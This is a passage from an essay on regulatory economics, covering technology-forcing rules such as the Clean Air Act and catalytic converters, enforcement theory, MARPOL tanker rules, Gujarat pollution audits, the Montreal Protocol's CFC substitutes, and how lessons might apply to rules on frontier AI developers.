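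But whether the authority holds firm depends partly on what companies have done. If most of them have developed a replacement, enforcing the rule causes little disruption and the authority has no reason to back down. If none of them has, enforcing the rule means closing factories, and most governments would rather grant an extension. Companies' expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling, because companies invest in a replacement if they expect the authority to hold firm and do nothing if they expect it to back down.

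Economists call this a commitment problem. It is worst where a few large employers dominate an industry, because a government can shut down one factory that ignored the rules but can hardly shut down all of the country's carmakers.

### The catalytic converter

The US Congress tried to commit itself in advance in the Clean Air Act of 1970. The Act is a famous example of technology forcing, which means setting a requirement that existing technology cannot meet at acceptable cost, so that companies must develop technology that can. New cars had to emit about 90% less pollution by the middle of the decade. Congress wrote the limits and dates into the law so officials would have little room to relax them. House negotiators proposed unlimited extensions, but the Senate's negotiators, led by Edmund Muskie, refused. The Act let the head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the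 standards for one year if carmakers could not meet them.

Carmakers had some reason to doubt that the government would resist industry pressure. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, describes a 1969 paper in which Charles Heinen, Chrysler's director of emission control, declared that the industry had already done what was needed. He estimated that developing technology to cut emissions further would cost the country $10 billion, and warned that cars would probably use more fuel. President Nixon signed the Act, but four months later he told car executives in his office that his views were "extremely pro-business".

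The EPA also struggled to find out what was technically possible. A 1969 consent decree had barred carmakers from sharing research on emission controls, and according to Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art*, this left an information vacuum. The agency therefore did its own technical assessments and held hearings, where it had to judge whether companies that said they could not comply were telling the truth.

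In May 1972 the EPA refused to suspend the standards, but a federal appeals court sent the matter back. EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973) names five manufacturers that had applied for a suspension, including General Motors, Ford and Chrysler. The agency's head, William Ruckelshaus, then granted the extra year but set interim standards for 1975, which Time described as a compromise. In June 1973 his acting successor wrote to two senators that the limits on carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons were clearly feasible, according to the Congressional Record.

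Congress then also eased the requirements in 1974 and 1977, both times at the industry's request. The table, based on EPA's *Milestones*, compares the original requirements with the final ones.

| Pollutant | Original limit (grams per mile) | Original deadline | Final limit (grams per mile) | Final deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 0.41 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 3.4 | 1981 |
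| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1.0 | 1981 |

Despite the delays, carmakers began to fit catalytic converters in 1975. These devices use a catalyst to turn exhaust gases into less harmful ones. General Motors had said in 1973 that putting catalysts in its 1975 models was out of the question. It later put them in 85% of its cars, according to an account in the Congressional Record. The interim standards probably explain much of this, because carmakers got more time but were never fully released from the rules.

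The converter required many other changes before it could work. Johnson explains that lead in petrol fouled the catalyst, so the government had to negotiate the removal of lead with oil companies and carmakers, and none of them liked the result. The converter also needed a predictable exhaust composition and a steady combustion temperature, so carmakers had to add sensors and eventually a computer. By 1981 most new cars had a three-way converter, which treats all three pollutants.

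Regulators then kept tightening the limits, much as Dugoua's ratchet would predict. By Johnson's account, the limit on nitrogen oxides fell from 3.1 grams per mile in 1975 to 1 gram in 1981 and 0.07 grams by 2004, a cut of about 98%. She thinks carmakers would have been unlikely to tackle emissions without regulation, but that engineers later became interested in managing combustion by computer and pursued the work for its own sake.

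Eugene Houdry had invented the first catalytic converter well before the Act, as Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* points out. The Act gave companies a reason to develop the idea into something they could fit to millions of cars. The same article argues that the technology would have developed more slowly if California had not been willing to push carmakers to meet tough standards. Johnson notes that the state was such a large market that carmakers could almost treat its standards as national ones, so federal delays may have mattered less than they seem to.

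Companies can also innovate in passing the test, because a rule makes it profitable to reduce whatever the authority measures, which may differ slightly from what it wants to reduce. Volkswagen installed software that fully activated its diesel cars' nitrogen oxide controls only under test conditions. Reynaert (2020), in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, studied a European Union emission standard for cars, using data from 1998 to 2011. Official emission ratings fell by 14%, partly because carmakers adopted new technology and partly because they gamed the tests, and the standard missed its target.

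### Predicted and actual costs

If rules regularly induce innovation, they should cost less than officials predict, because official estimates usually ignore technology that does not exist yet. Harrington and colleagues tested this on 25 environmental and workplace safety rules, 18 of them from US federal agencies. They compared the regulator's predictions with the findings of later studies, and counted a prediction as accurate if the result was within 25% of it or within the regulator's own margin of error.

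| Prediction | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Impossible to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in pollution or exposure | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

Regulators overestimated the total cost of 12 of the 25 rules and underestimated it for two. No judgement was possible for six others. Earlier surveys had similar results. In 1980, a consulting firm found that EPA forecasts of capital spending ranged from 26% below the actual figure to 156% above it, and that industry's overestimates were somewhat larger.

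Some of the savings did come from new technology. Makers of PVC plastic had to reduce their workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, a toxic gas. Within a year of the rule, a company was selling a process to strip the gas out of the plastic, which the regulator had not foreseen. When the government limited sulphur dioxide from power stations, the devices that remove it from smoke captured about 95% of it, compared with a predicted 80% to 85%. In the published version of the study, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) consider unexpected innovation especially important for rules that use economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits.

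But a rule can also be cheap because it achieves less than planned. Bringing US coke ovens under a 1976 workplace standard cost far less than the regulator predicted, mainly because many companies did not fully comply. In other cases, officials overestimated how much pollution needed removing, softened the rule after estimating its cost, or published the highest plausible cost estimate instead of the most likely one. Cheaper rail transport of low-sulphur coal would have reduced sulphur dioxide by about two million tons without any rule.

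Cost per unit of reduction is therefore a better test of innovation than total cost, but the evidence of innovation is weaker on that test. For the two federal agencies in the sample, estimates of unit cost were too high for six rules, too low for six and accurate for six. Most of the overestimates came from rules based on incentives and from states and foreign governments. Some hoped-for technology also never appeared. When the US workplace regulator limited exposure to lead, it expected smelters to adopt cleaner processes. Companies mostly gave their workers respirators instead, the only American smelter using one of the new processes went bankrupt, and lead levels in the plants' air stayed extremely high for years.

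Harrington and colleagues could include only rules whose actual costs someone had studied in detail, and such studies are rare. Eight of the 25 rules used economic incentives, which are a tiny share of all regulation but are popular with the economists who do the studies. The sample also leaves out rules that a government abandoned because they looked too expensive. If some of those would have been as costly as predicted, the sample makes regulation look cheaper than it is.

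Delays also complicate the comparison between predicted and actual costs. When companies protest that a rule is too expensive, governments often delay it, and companies may find cheaper methods in the meantime. The original estimate then looks too high, although the rule might have cost nearly that much if it had taken effect at once. So a fall in costs does not prove that the rule caused it. Overall, the studies give reason to discount predictions of ruinous cost, especially from industry, but not to assume that every strict rule will lead to a cheap way to comply.

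### Why companies may want a rule

Companies often support rules on their own industry, which can make those rules easier to enforce. A company that has already paid to comply has a reason to report rivals that cheat and to oppose repeal. It may support a rule for honourable reasons, but it can also have at least three commercial motives.

A common rule protects companies that would like to behave better but fear losing sales. Phil Myers, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, said in 1970 that individual buyers would not voluntarily pay extra for a car with emission controls. A carmaker that added the controls alone would have had to charge more for a car that buyers did not prefer. If every carmaker has to add them, none loses customers to the others for doing so. Dugoua makes a similar point about the Montreal Protocol.

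Companies can also earn higher margins on the replacement than on the old product, especially if they hold patents on the replacement. The usual example is DuPont, which supported controls on the chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol.

Finally, a rule can hurt rivals more than it hurts its supporters. Suppose every company in an industry must spend $10 million a year on audits. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, and half of revenue for one that takes in $20 million. The large company may support the rule because the cost could drive the small one out of the market.

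George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. This is usually called regulatory capture, meaning that an authority comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Stigler thought one benefit industries seek is power over substitutes, as when butter producers want the government to suppress margarine. This is a problem for the optimistic view of industry support, because a captured rule may remove a permitted substitute instead of creating one.

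Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked for US regulators, described a more mixed coalition in 1983. Baptists thought drinking was wrong, so they supported laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Bootleggers benefited from the same laws because they could sell without competition that day. The Baptists gave politicians a moral argument they could repeat in public, and the bootleggers had money at stake. Yandle thought that lasting regulation often needs both kinds of supporter.

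A rule can be good even if a company supports it out of self-interest. If the company says it can comply at a reasonable cost and then does, the regulator learns that compliance is affordable, which the rest of the industry had an interest in hiding. But the details of the rule matter, because a company can support it in public while lobbying for exemptions that suit it.

### AI developers as supporters

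Some developers of frontier AI backed legislation on their own industry in 2026. Anthropic had already endorsed a California law in September 2025 that requires large developers to publish their safety plans. It argued that without such a law, competition would tempt developers to cut back on safety work and disclosure. This "level playing field" argument is plausible in a race where a developer can lose its lead by spending a few weeks on testing.

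In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue a strategy of regulatory capture that was harming start-ups. Critics like Sacks argue that established developers want rules that they can afford and newcomers can't. Established developers might also gain from restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because those models compete with the ones they sell.

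Both readings could be right about the same company, as Yandle's story suggests, so it makes more sense to judge a particular law by what it would do. The California law puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it is poorly suited to driving out start-ups. The critics have a stronger case against a licensing system that covers small developers, or a ban on releasing open-weight models, because either could remove competitors altogether.

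How much the law would change what its supporters already do also matters. A developer that already publishes safety plans gives up little by endorsing a duty to publish them, so its endorsement is weak evidence that it would accept a cap on training. Carmakers had good reason to prefer one national standard to a different one in each state, but they still fought to delay the national standard once it required large cuts.

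### What a rule on frontier AI could induce

A rule on frontier AI could well lead to useful research. If developers had to show that their models would not help anyone build a biological weapon, they would have more reason to pay for better tests and safeguards. The closest parallel is the catalytic converter, which removed much of the harm from exhaust while leaving the car just as useful to drivers. A good safeguard could likewise block a small number of dangerous uses and still give most users the model they wanted.

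Another possibility is verification hardware, chips or attached devices that can prove how much computation a developer has used, ideally without revealing anything else about its work. Few customers would pay for this without a rule requiring it, so it is a natural candidate for induced innovation. It would mainly make violations easier to detect, which raises the expected penalty. It could also make restraint less risky for a country that fears its rivals will cheat.

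Neither of these replaces the capability that a cap or ban would take away. A refrigerator with a new refrigerant still keeps food cold, but a well-tested small model may not do what a larger, forbidden model could have done. Safety research makes it cheaper to comply with a safety standard, but it does much less to reduce what developers and users lose under a cap.

A cap on the computation used in training would also give developers more reason to research ways to get the same capability from less computation. Their methods would be legal, like Chicago's thick plastic bags, and could defeat the purpose of the cap in the same way. The authority could lower the cap as methods improved, or limit what a model can do instead of how much computation went into it. Limiting capability would require a reliable way to measure it. Capability is much harder to measure than grams of pollution per mile,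 and carmakers found ways to game even the pollution test.

Tightening a rule step by step is harder with a cap on AI than with a safety standard. Under the Montreal Protocol, research on replacements made each further cut cheaper. With AI, progress in safety could let governments demand better safeguards over time, but progress in capability could raise the value of what a cap forbids. If that value rose faster than safe alternatives improved, obeying the cap would cost more each year, and governments would face growing pressure to abandon it.

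## The view that detection and penalties decide

The first two views concern ways to make obeying a rule cheaper. The third view is that people may obey a rule even if doing so stays expensive, as long as violations are easy to see and somebody punishes them. The best evidence comes from a 1970s treaty that required oil tanker owners to spend about $5 million per ship on ballast tanks that earned them nothing. Nearly all of them complied, but tanker crews widely ignored another rule in the same treaty that cost much less to follow.

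### Why the largest possible fine is not the answer

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that people break a rule when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and money. He then asks how hard an authority should try to stop them, given that policing and punishment are costly too. The best policy minimises the sum of three losses:

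total loss = *D* + *C* + *b* × *π* × *P* × *n*

Here *n* is the number of offences, *D* is the harm they do minus what offenders gain, and *C* is the cost of catching and convicting offenders. As before, *π* is the probability of punishment and *P* is its size. The last term is the cost of the punishments. The factor *b* is about zero for fines, because other people receive the money that the offender loses. It is above one for prison, because the prisoner suffers and taxpayers also pay for the guards.

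For someone who treats a gamble as worth its average outcome, a 10% chance of a $10 million fine is as bad as a 1% chance of a $100 million fine. But catching one violator in a hundred takes far fewer inspectors than catching ten. Becker shows that the cheapest policy for such offenders is to bring the probability of detection close to zero and raise the penalty to match, so in principle an authority could enforce any rule with one inspector and a large enough fine.

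One obstacle is that offenders can't pay more than they own. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, point out that fines deter too little when an offender's wealth is smaller than the harm. If the factory that would have to spend $2 million to comply has an owner worth $10 million, the authority must catch at least one violator in five to deter violations, whatever fine the law sets. If the owner is worth $4 million, the authority must catch at least one in two. Joseph Harrington (2010), in *Comment on Antitrust Sanctions*, summarises an argument by Douglas Ginsburg and Joshua Wright that fines on companies cannot go high enough to deter price-fixing. Ginsburg and Wright want authorities to pursue individuals more aggressively, above all by barring them from similar jobs.

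Setting every penalty at the maximum also removes any reason to stop at a small offence. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974, first published in 1970), Stigler calls this missing incentive marginal deterrence. If a thief loses a hand for taking $5, he may as well take $5,000. A factory that faces the same ruinous fine for slightly exceeding a pollution limit as for dumping all its waste has no reason to keep the excess small. Penalties therefore have to rise with the seriousness of the offence, so most must be below the maximum.

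Severe penalties can also make punishment less likely. Becker notes that juries and judges may refuse to convict when the punishment seems excessive. Eighteenth-century English law threatened death for many lesser crimes, but the courts seldom carried it out. Every system also punishes some innocent people, and larger penalties make those mistakes worse. Garvie and Keeler (1994) mention some offenders' dislike of risk as another reason for moderation. Even a small chance of ruin is a heavy burden for such people, and that burden counts as a harm to society even if it deters them.

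Becker's limited evidence suggests that the probability of punishment matters more than its size. He cites studies of seven serious crimes in which the number of offences usually responded more to the chance of conviction than to the length of the sentence. He infers that offenders like taking risks, though they may instead pay little attention to punishments that seem remote. Companies with legal advice may respond differently from the people who commit these crimes, but the limit on assets applies to both.

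### What it costs to catch violators

According to Becker's figures, American police and courts spent about $500 per reported serious crime in 1965 and about $2,000 per arrest. Offenders can bear part of this cost through fines. Polinsky and Shavell (1992), in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, find that the best fine should rise to reflect costs that grow with the number of offenders, such as the cost of prosecution, but that fixed costs, such as the upkeep of a laboratory, do not directly affect it.

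Stigler was more worried about how agencies spend their money. In 1966 the US Federal Trade Commission inspected 12,625 plants to check fur and textile labels, and settled 213 cases at a cost of $1.27 million plus overhead. It had no way to tell whether that was too much or too little enforcement. Stigler's test is whether another dollar of enforcement would prevent at least a dollar of harm. An agency that wants an impressive annual report will instead pursue many easy cases and leave the worst violators alone.

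Sometimes the public wants weak enforcement. A legislature that has lost interest in a law can cut the enforcement budget much more easily than it can repeal the law, and Stigler thinks this flexibility is desirable. It also makes the penalties in a statute a poor guide to the expected penalty.

### The Harrington paradox

In some industries, firms seem to comply more often than the compliance condition predicts. The EPA rarely pursued the violations it observed, and when it did, the penalties were small compared with the cost of complying. Firms still complied a significant part of the time. Economists call this the Harrington paradox, after Winston Harrington, who proposed an explanation in 1988.

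In his model, the authority sorts firms into two groups by their past record. It rarely inspects the trusted group and punishes it lightly, but watches the suspect group closely. A trusted firm caught breaking the rule becomes a suspect, and a suspect that passes an inspection has some chance of regaining trust.

Suppose complying costs a firm $60,000 a year. Each year the authority inspects a quarter of trusted firms, and it moves violators to the suspect group without fining them. It inspects half of the suspects and fines violators $80,000. A suspect that passes an inspection has an even chance of returning to the trusted group. A firm that always breaks the rule soon becomes a permanent suspect and pays an average of $40,000 a year in fines, which is less than the cost of complying. But a firm that complies only while it is a suspect has an even lower average cost of $30,000 a year, because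 it has a one-in-four chance of leaving either group each year and so spends half its time in each.

The firm complies half the time and never pays a fine. If the authority spread the same number of inspections evenly over all firms, the expected penalty would be only $30,000 a year and no firm would comply. The extra incentive comes from the prospect of fewer inspections in the trusted group.

Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, objects that the result depends heavily on all firms being identical and on the authority knowing their compliance costs. In the example, complying while a suspect would cost a firm with a compliance cost of $90,000 an average of $45,000 a year, so it would rather pay the fines forever. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, had laboratory participants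 move between two such groups. Their compliance changed less sharply than Harrington's model predicts, and a simple model of people who make mistakes fitted the results.

*Regulatory dealing* offers another explanation: an agency tolerates some violations in exchange for compliance elsewhere. Suppose a company has two plants, each with an expected penalty of $1 million, and complying would cost $1.5 million at one and $3 million at the other. It would normally break the rule at both. If the agency offers to ignore violations at the second plant as long as the first complies, the company saves $0.5 million by accepting. An observer would see the agency ignore violations and the company comply more than the fines can explain.

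The paradox may also be partly an illusion. Official figures overstate compliance, as the audit of sources on the EPA's compliant list showed. In 2006, Karine Nyborg and Kjetil Telle found in Norwegian data roughly the pattern that the ordinary theory predicts. Firms often committed minor violations, which the authority seldom punished, but rarely committed serious ones, for which the threat of harsh punishment was credible.

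Companies may also comply for reasons other than fines. A company may fear that customers, neighbours or lenders will hear about a violation, since publicity can do it more harm than the penalty. Managers may also think they ought to obey the law, at least while they believe their competitors do. Both motives probably matter, but they are hard to measure separately from the fear of punishment, because a company with a bad reputation also attracts inspectors.

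Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite built a theory of enforcement around these mixed motives in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They recommend that a regulator start with advice and persuasion and, if a company won't cooperate, move to warnings, fines, prosecution and finally the loss of its licence. When the company improves, the regulator becomes lenient again. Starting with punishment would antagonise companies that meant to comply, while relying on persuasion alone would let the others take advantage. The approach saves money because most cases are resolved by talking, but only if companies believe that the regulator would withdraw a licence if milder sanctions failed.

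### Oil tankers

After unloading, tankers used to fill some of their cargo tanks with seawater as ballast and wash out the others. The oil left on the walls mixed with the water, and captains pumped the mixture into the sea before arriving to load again. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, puts the loss at 400 tons of oil per voyage for an average tanker, or about 0.4% of the cargo. In total, tankers deliberately discharged at least a million tons a year, about twice as much oil as accidents put into the sea.

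Governments had tried to regulate intentional oil pollution since the 1950s without much success. According to Mitchell's *Intentional Oil Pollution* (1993), Britain led the early efforts with moderate commitment and limited power to influence others. The United States then took over with a stronger desire for controls, much more power and more than 15 years of failed policies to learn from. The resulting treaty, MARPOL, used two approaches at once.

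One approach was to limit discharges. Within 50 miles of land, captains could release only water that left no visible trace of oil. Farther out, they could release up to 60 litres of oil per mile. The total for any one voyage could not exceed 1/15,000th of the ship's cargo capacity. A tanker that would otherwise have dumped 400 tons could therefore release only about 7 tons.

The other approach was to require equipment. Large tankers built after 1982 needed separate ballast tanks, which never hold oil, and a system for washing the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of seawater. Those built from 1980 to 1982 needed the separate tanks, and older ships could have either. The separate tanks added $5 million to the price of a ship and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, while limiting discharges carefully could save $17,000 a voyage in recovered oil. Oil and shipping companies generally supported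 the discharge limits, but most shipping countries objected to the equipment.

Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, found much higher compliance with the equipment rule than with the discharge limits, even though the limits had low compliance costs and industry support. By the early 1990s, well over nine in ten large tankers had the equipment the treaty required, while violations of the discharge limits remained common. The savings from recovered oil were a weaker incentive than they seem, because much of the oil belonged to the cargo owner, while an independent shipowner had to do the work of saving it. Mitchell considers the incentive to break either rule strong. The main difference between the rules was who could catch violators and what they could then do about them.

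| Rule | Who could detect a violation | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| No visible oil near the coast | Aircraft and naval patrols, while the oil was still in the water | Courts of the country that detected it |
| At most 60 litres per mile farther out | Aircraft and naval patrols | Courts of the country where the ship was registered |
| At most 1/15,000th of capacity per voyage | Inspectors in oil-exporting ports, who could infer a violation from suspiciously clean tanks | Courts of the exporting country or the country of registration |
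| Separate tanks and crude oil washing | Surveyors during construction, and inspectors in any port afterwards | Courts of the inspecting country, or port officials who detained the ship |

A captain who pumped out oil at night, far from land, ran little risk of being punished. Even if a patrol found the slick, it had to prove which ship had left it. Countries of registration earned fees from the ships they were supposed to prosecute. Exporting countries were best placed to see the total discharge, but they had little reason to delay a customer's tanker over oil that washed up on other countries' beaches.

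It was much harder for an owner to avoid installing the tanks. He needed a shipyard to build an illegal ship, a surveyor to approve it and an insurer to cover it. Then the ship had to trade for years without an inspector noticing that the tanks were missing. From June 1981, the U.S. Coast Guard applied the equipment rules to foreign tankers entering American waters, so a ship without the equipment was cut off from one of the world's largest oil markets. The Coast Guard also required new ships to carry a certificate of compliance by October 1983, and other ships a year later.

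Port officials could also detain a ship, without first winning a court case, until it was no longer a threat to the sea. An idle tanker loses money every day. In another article from the same year, Mitchell (1994) writes that the successful rules "coerced compliance by preventing most violations". Most owners hardly had to consider whether to risk a fine, because they could not easily get an illegal ship built.

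This is unusually good evidence, since both rules applied to the same industry and countries over the same period. But the rules differed in several ways at once, so the comparison can't show how much of the success came from early checks, how much from detention and how much from American pressure. It also has limited bearing on bans, because the tanks were a costly permitted substitute, and an owner who bought them could go on carrying oil.

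### Auditors and inspectors in Gujarat

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran two field experiments with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, one testing information and the other testing inspections.

Gujarat required many polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year. The plants chose and paid their own auditors, so the auditors had good reason to report what the plants wanted. In the first experiment, published in 2013, the researchers changed this system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The regulator assigned each of these plants an auditor by lottery and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements soon afterwards, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings.

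Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a violating plant as compliant. The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on a combined measure of air and water pollution, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to say which mattered most. The legal penalties stayed the same throughout.

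The second experiment, published in 2018, covered 960 plants. The regulator roughly doubled the number of inspections at a randomly chosen half of them, and picked most of the extra visits at random too, but compliance rose only slightly.

Part of the explanation is that the regulator was already choosing its targets well. The researchers estimate that, left to itself, it would inspect half the plants less than once a year and the dirtiest up to ten times a year. Random visits mostly reached plants with moderate violations. The regulator's main penalties were closing a plant or cutting off its water and electricity, and it reserved these for extreme polluters. A moderate violator could therefore expect an inspector to find the problem and do little about it. In the researchers' model, visits the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

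Doubling the inspections did not come close to doubling the expected penalty, because the regulator rarely punished the violations it detected. Honest audits helped more, probably because they exposed the extreme polluters whom the regulator was willing to punish.

### When visibility makes up for high cost

The tankers and the Gujarat plants suggest that a costly rule is more likely to hold without a cheap substitute if the activity passes through a chokepoint, a stage with so few suppliers or sites that an authority can watch or control it. Large tankers came from a limited number of shipyards, and they could earn money only by visiting ports. An authority can inspect a few dozen sites thoroughly, which it can't do across the open ocean.

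Durable equipment is easier to police than a passing act, because one violation stays visible for years. Suppose a tanker without the required tanks makes 20 port visits a year, and each carries a 5% chance of an inspection. The chance that it escapes inspection all year is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. Over five years it is less than 1%. Even patchy enforcement can then be enough, which is fortunate, since Maritime Reporter's *Coast Guard Improves Inspection Program To Detect Unsafe Tankers* (1992) describes an American programme with too few inspectors, some of them inexperienced. (Durability is also one reason why proposals for AI regulation so often involve monitoring chips.)

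Inspectors also need to be independent of those they inspect. Gujarat's auditors had all the access they needed but filed false reports until someone other than the firms they audited chose and paid them. Several countries checked tankers, so a lax official in one port could not protect a ship in the next.

Finally, the checker must have a sanction it is willing to use. Detention worked partly because it was moderate. A port could hold one tanker without disrupting the oil supply, and release it as soon as the owner fixed the problem. A regulator whose only serious sanction is to close a large employer will hesitate to use it, and companies will notice that hesitation.

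These conditions make a rule easier to enforce, but they do not guarantee that it will work. Inspectors also need to be able to see something closely tied to the harm. Separate ballast tanks met this requirement because they keep ballast water clean whatever the captain does. Newer rules require ships to treat ballast water so that it doesn't carry invasive species. Chen argues in *Why ballast water rules approve systems but do not police discharges* that regulators check whether a ship has an approved treatment system but neglect the quality of the water it discharges. A ship with the right papers could then still release live organisms.

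### Evasion and lobbying

The main objection to relying on penalties is that larger penalties make firms work harder to avoid being caught. Suppose a factory can comply with a rule for $2 million and faces a 30% chance of a $10 million fine if it doesn't. The expected fine is $3 million, so it complies. If it could spend $0.8 million on concealment and reduce the chance to 10%, breaking the rule would cost it only $1.8 million on average. Raising the fine to $20 million would restore compliance, but it would also double what concealment saves in expected fines, from $2 million to $4 million, so the factory would have reason to look for a better way to hide violations.

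This kind of evasion is harder when a rule requires large, durable equipment, because no shipowner could afford to hide a missing ballast tank. Software that detects a pollution test, like Volkswagen's, is far easier to hide. The objection is therefore strongest where inspectors have to rely on measurements that the firm can manipulate.

Firms can also spend money on changing the rule or weakening the agency that enforces it. Stigler observed that regulated businesses may lobby to limit an agency's budget, or keep it so busy with costly procedures that it has to neglect other work. A rule whose violations are easy to see may encourage lobbying, because a company that can't cheat has to influence the rule before it is adopted. In the tanker negotiations, the United States first proposed double hulls, which cost even more than separate ballast tanks, and shipping countries accepted the tanks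 largely to avoid the double hulls.

If a chokepoint has only ten companies, an authority can watch them closely, but they can also agree on a lobbying campaign and share its cost much more easily than ten thousand could. If each stands to lose billions, they can afford to fight the rule for years, and the authority needs political support that lasts at least as long.

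## Did substitutes come before the rule? CFCs and leaded petrol

Both sides cite the treaty that saved the ozone layer. If manufacturers already had cheap replacements for the chemicals it restricts, the treaty sped up a change that was coming anyway, and we can learn little from it about things that are hard to replace. If manufacturers developed replacements because of the treaty, governments can sometimes regulate first and expect substitutes to follow. It therefore matters what the companies knew about replacements and when they knew it.

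### From spray cans to Montreal

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers introduced them in 1928 to replace refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable. CFCs were safe to handle, stable and cheap, so companies also used them to propel sprays, blow foam and clean microchips. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that this stability was dangerous. CFCs last long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where they release chlorine that destroys ozone, the gas that shields the ground from ultraviolet light.

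American shoppers reacted before their government did, cutting their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, according to Sunstein. In 1978 the EPA banned CFCs as propellants in all but essential sprays, and US production of these aerosols fell by nearly 95%. The ban fits the first view well because pump sprays and roll-on deodorants were already on sale, and Dugoua describes the switch as practically free. The ban also led to hardly any research on the chemicals that would later replace CFCs in other uses.

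CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators, air conditioners and foams. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, reported on possible replacements in 1979. Edward Parson, who wrote a standard history of the treaty, summarised the report in a reply to Grist. DuPont thought that replacements were possible in principle, but that all of them had serious problems, would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and would need ten years of research. In 1980 the EPA proposed to freeze the remaining uses of CFCs. Industry blocked the proposal, and an administration hostile to regulation took office the next year. DuPont and the other producers had stopped their research by about 1981, because few customers would pay more for a replacement that no law required.

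The threat of regulation returned in the mid-1980s. In 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research and take unspecified "appropriate" measures. The same year, scientists reported that the ozone above Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957. DuPont resumed its research in 1986, according to *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000). At an EPA workshop that summer, the company repeated its 1979 assessment, having done no research in between. This time, Parson says, most of the audience took it as good news, because it meant that some of the replacements would probably be usable with several years of work and a higher price.

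That August the American industry's association cautiously endorsed something like a freeze on emissions, but it also said in 1986 that fully satisfactory alternatives would not be available in the foreseeable future. Governments knew little more. In a paper for the British trade department, *An Assessment of the Economic Costs of Alternative Regulatory Strategies*, Ambler (1986) gave no figures for the cost of controls because there had been too little time and the uncertainty was too great. Ambler expected a limit on production to raise the price of CFCs until the least valuable uses disappeared, and the higher price to encourage work on substitutes and recycling.

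In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal on the 50% cut. American producers, who had accepted at most a freeze, protested that the alternatives were unproven. Parson says they kept protesting into early 1988 while rapidly expanding their research. In March 1988 a scientific panel confirmed that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

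The parties agreed in London in 1990 to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. They could act this fast partly because the treaty had an unusual procedure for tightening the schedule for chemicals it already covered. DeSombre explains that a two-thirds majority could bind every member, including those that had voted against the change, so the parties did not have to wait for 100 legislatures to ratify it.

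### What "available" means

Much of the disagreement about CFCs comes from different meanings of "available". Chemists can know about a molecule for decades before anyone shows that it is safe and works in a real machine, and a company may then need more years to make it cheaply in large amounts.

Chemists knew where to look for replacements. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, which does much less damage to ozone, and replacing both gives HFC-32, which contains no chlorine. Patents on compounds of this kind go back to the 1930s.

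| Stage | What it requires | Position in 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Known on paper | A formula and a way to make small amounts | Reached decades earlier for the leading candidates |
| Tested product | Evidence on toxicity and environmental effects, and trials in real equipment | Reached for a few uses, but not for most refrigeration |
| Cheap at scale | Large plants and a price that customers will pay | Reached for HCFC-22, which companies already made in bulk, but not for the main new refrigerants |

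Producers estimated around 1981 that substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs. DeSombre says many substitutes sold for five to ten times the price. Two economists estimated in 1983 that just holding CFC production at its 1980 level would raise prices by 500% to 1,000%, which implies they expected users to find switching very hard.

But a replacement chemical can be expensive and still add little to the price of the product that contains it. Suppose a refrigerator contains $0.50 of CFC and sells for $500. A replacement at ten times the price adds $4.50, or less than 1%. The manufacturer also has to redesign the compressor and test new lubricants, which may cost far more, but it can spread that cost over millions of refrigerators. This is probably why an industry could honestly describe the alternatives as very costly in 1986 and then adopt them within a decade without consumers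 noticing much.

### Sunstein against Parson

Sunstein claims that American manufacturers "had already initiated a transition to safe CFC-alternatives". Dugoua quotes this claim as typical of the view she wants to test. Sunstein also writes that industry's position began to shift in 1986, apparently because of significant progress on substitutes. He admits that the reasons remain unclear and suggests three others: CFCs were not especially profitable, the companies worried about their public image, and they saw a chance to sell new products in which they had an advantage over foreign rivals.

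Parson calls the belief that alternatives were ready "simply erroneous". He says the crucial advances came from early 1988 onwards, after governments had decided on the 50% cut, and that the threat of the cut motivated them. Companies solved many separate problems, each involving a particular chemical in a particular use, rather than making a single breakthrough. Yet Sunstein cites Parson's own book for the progress of 1986.

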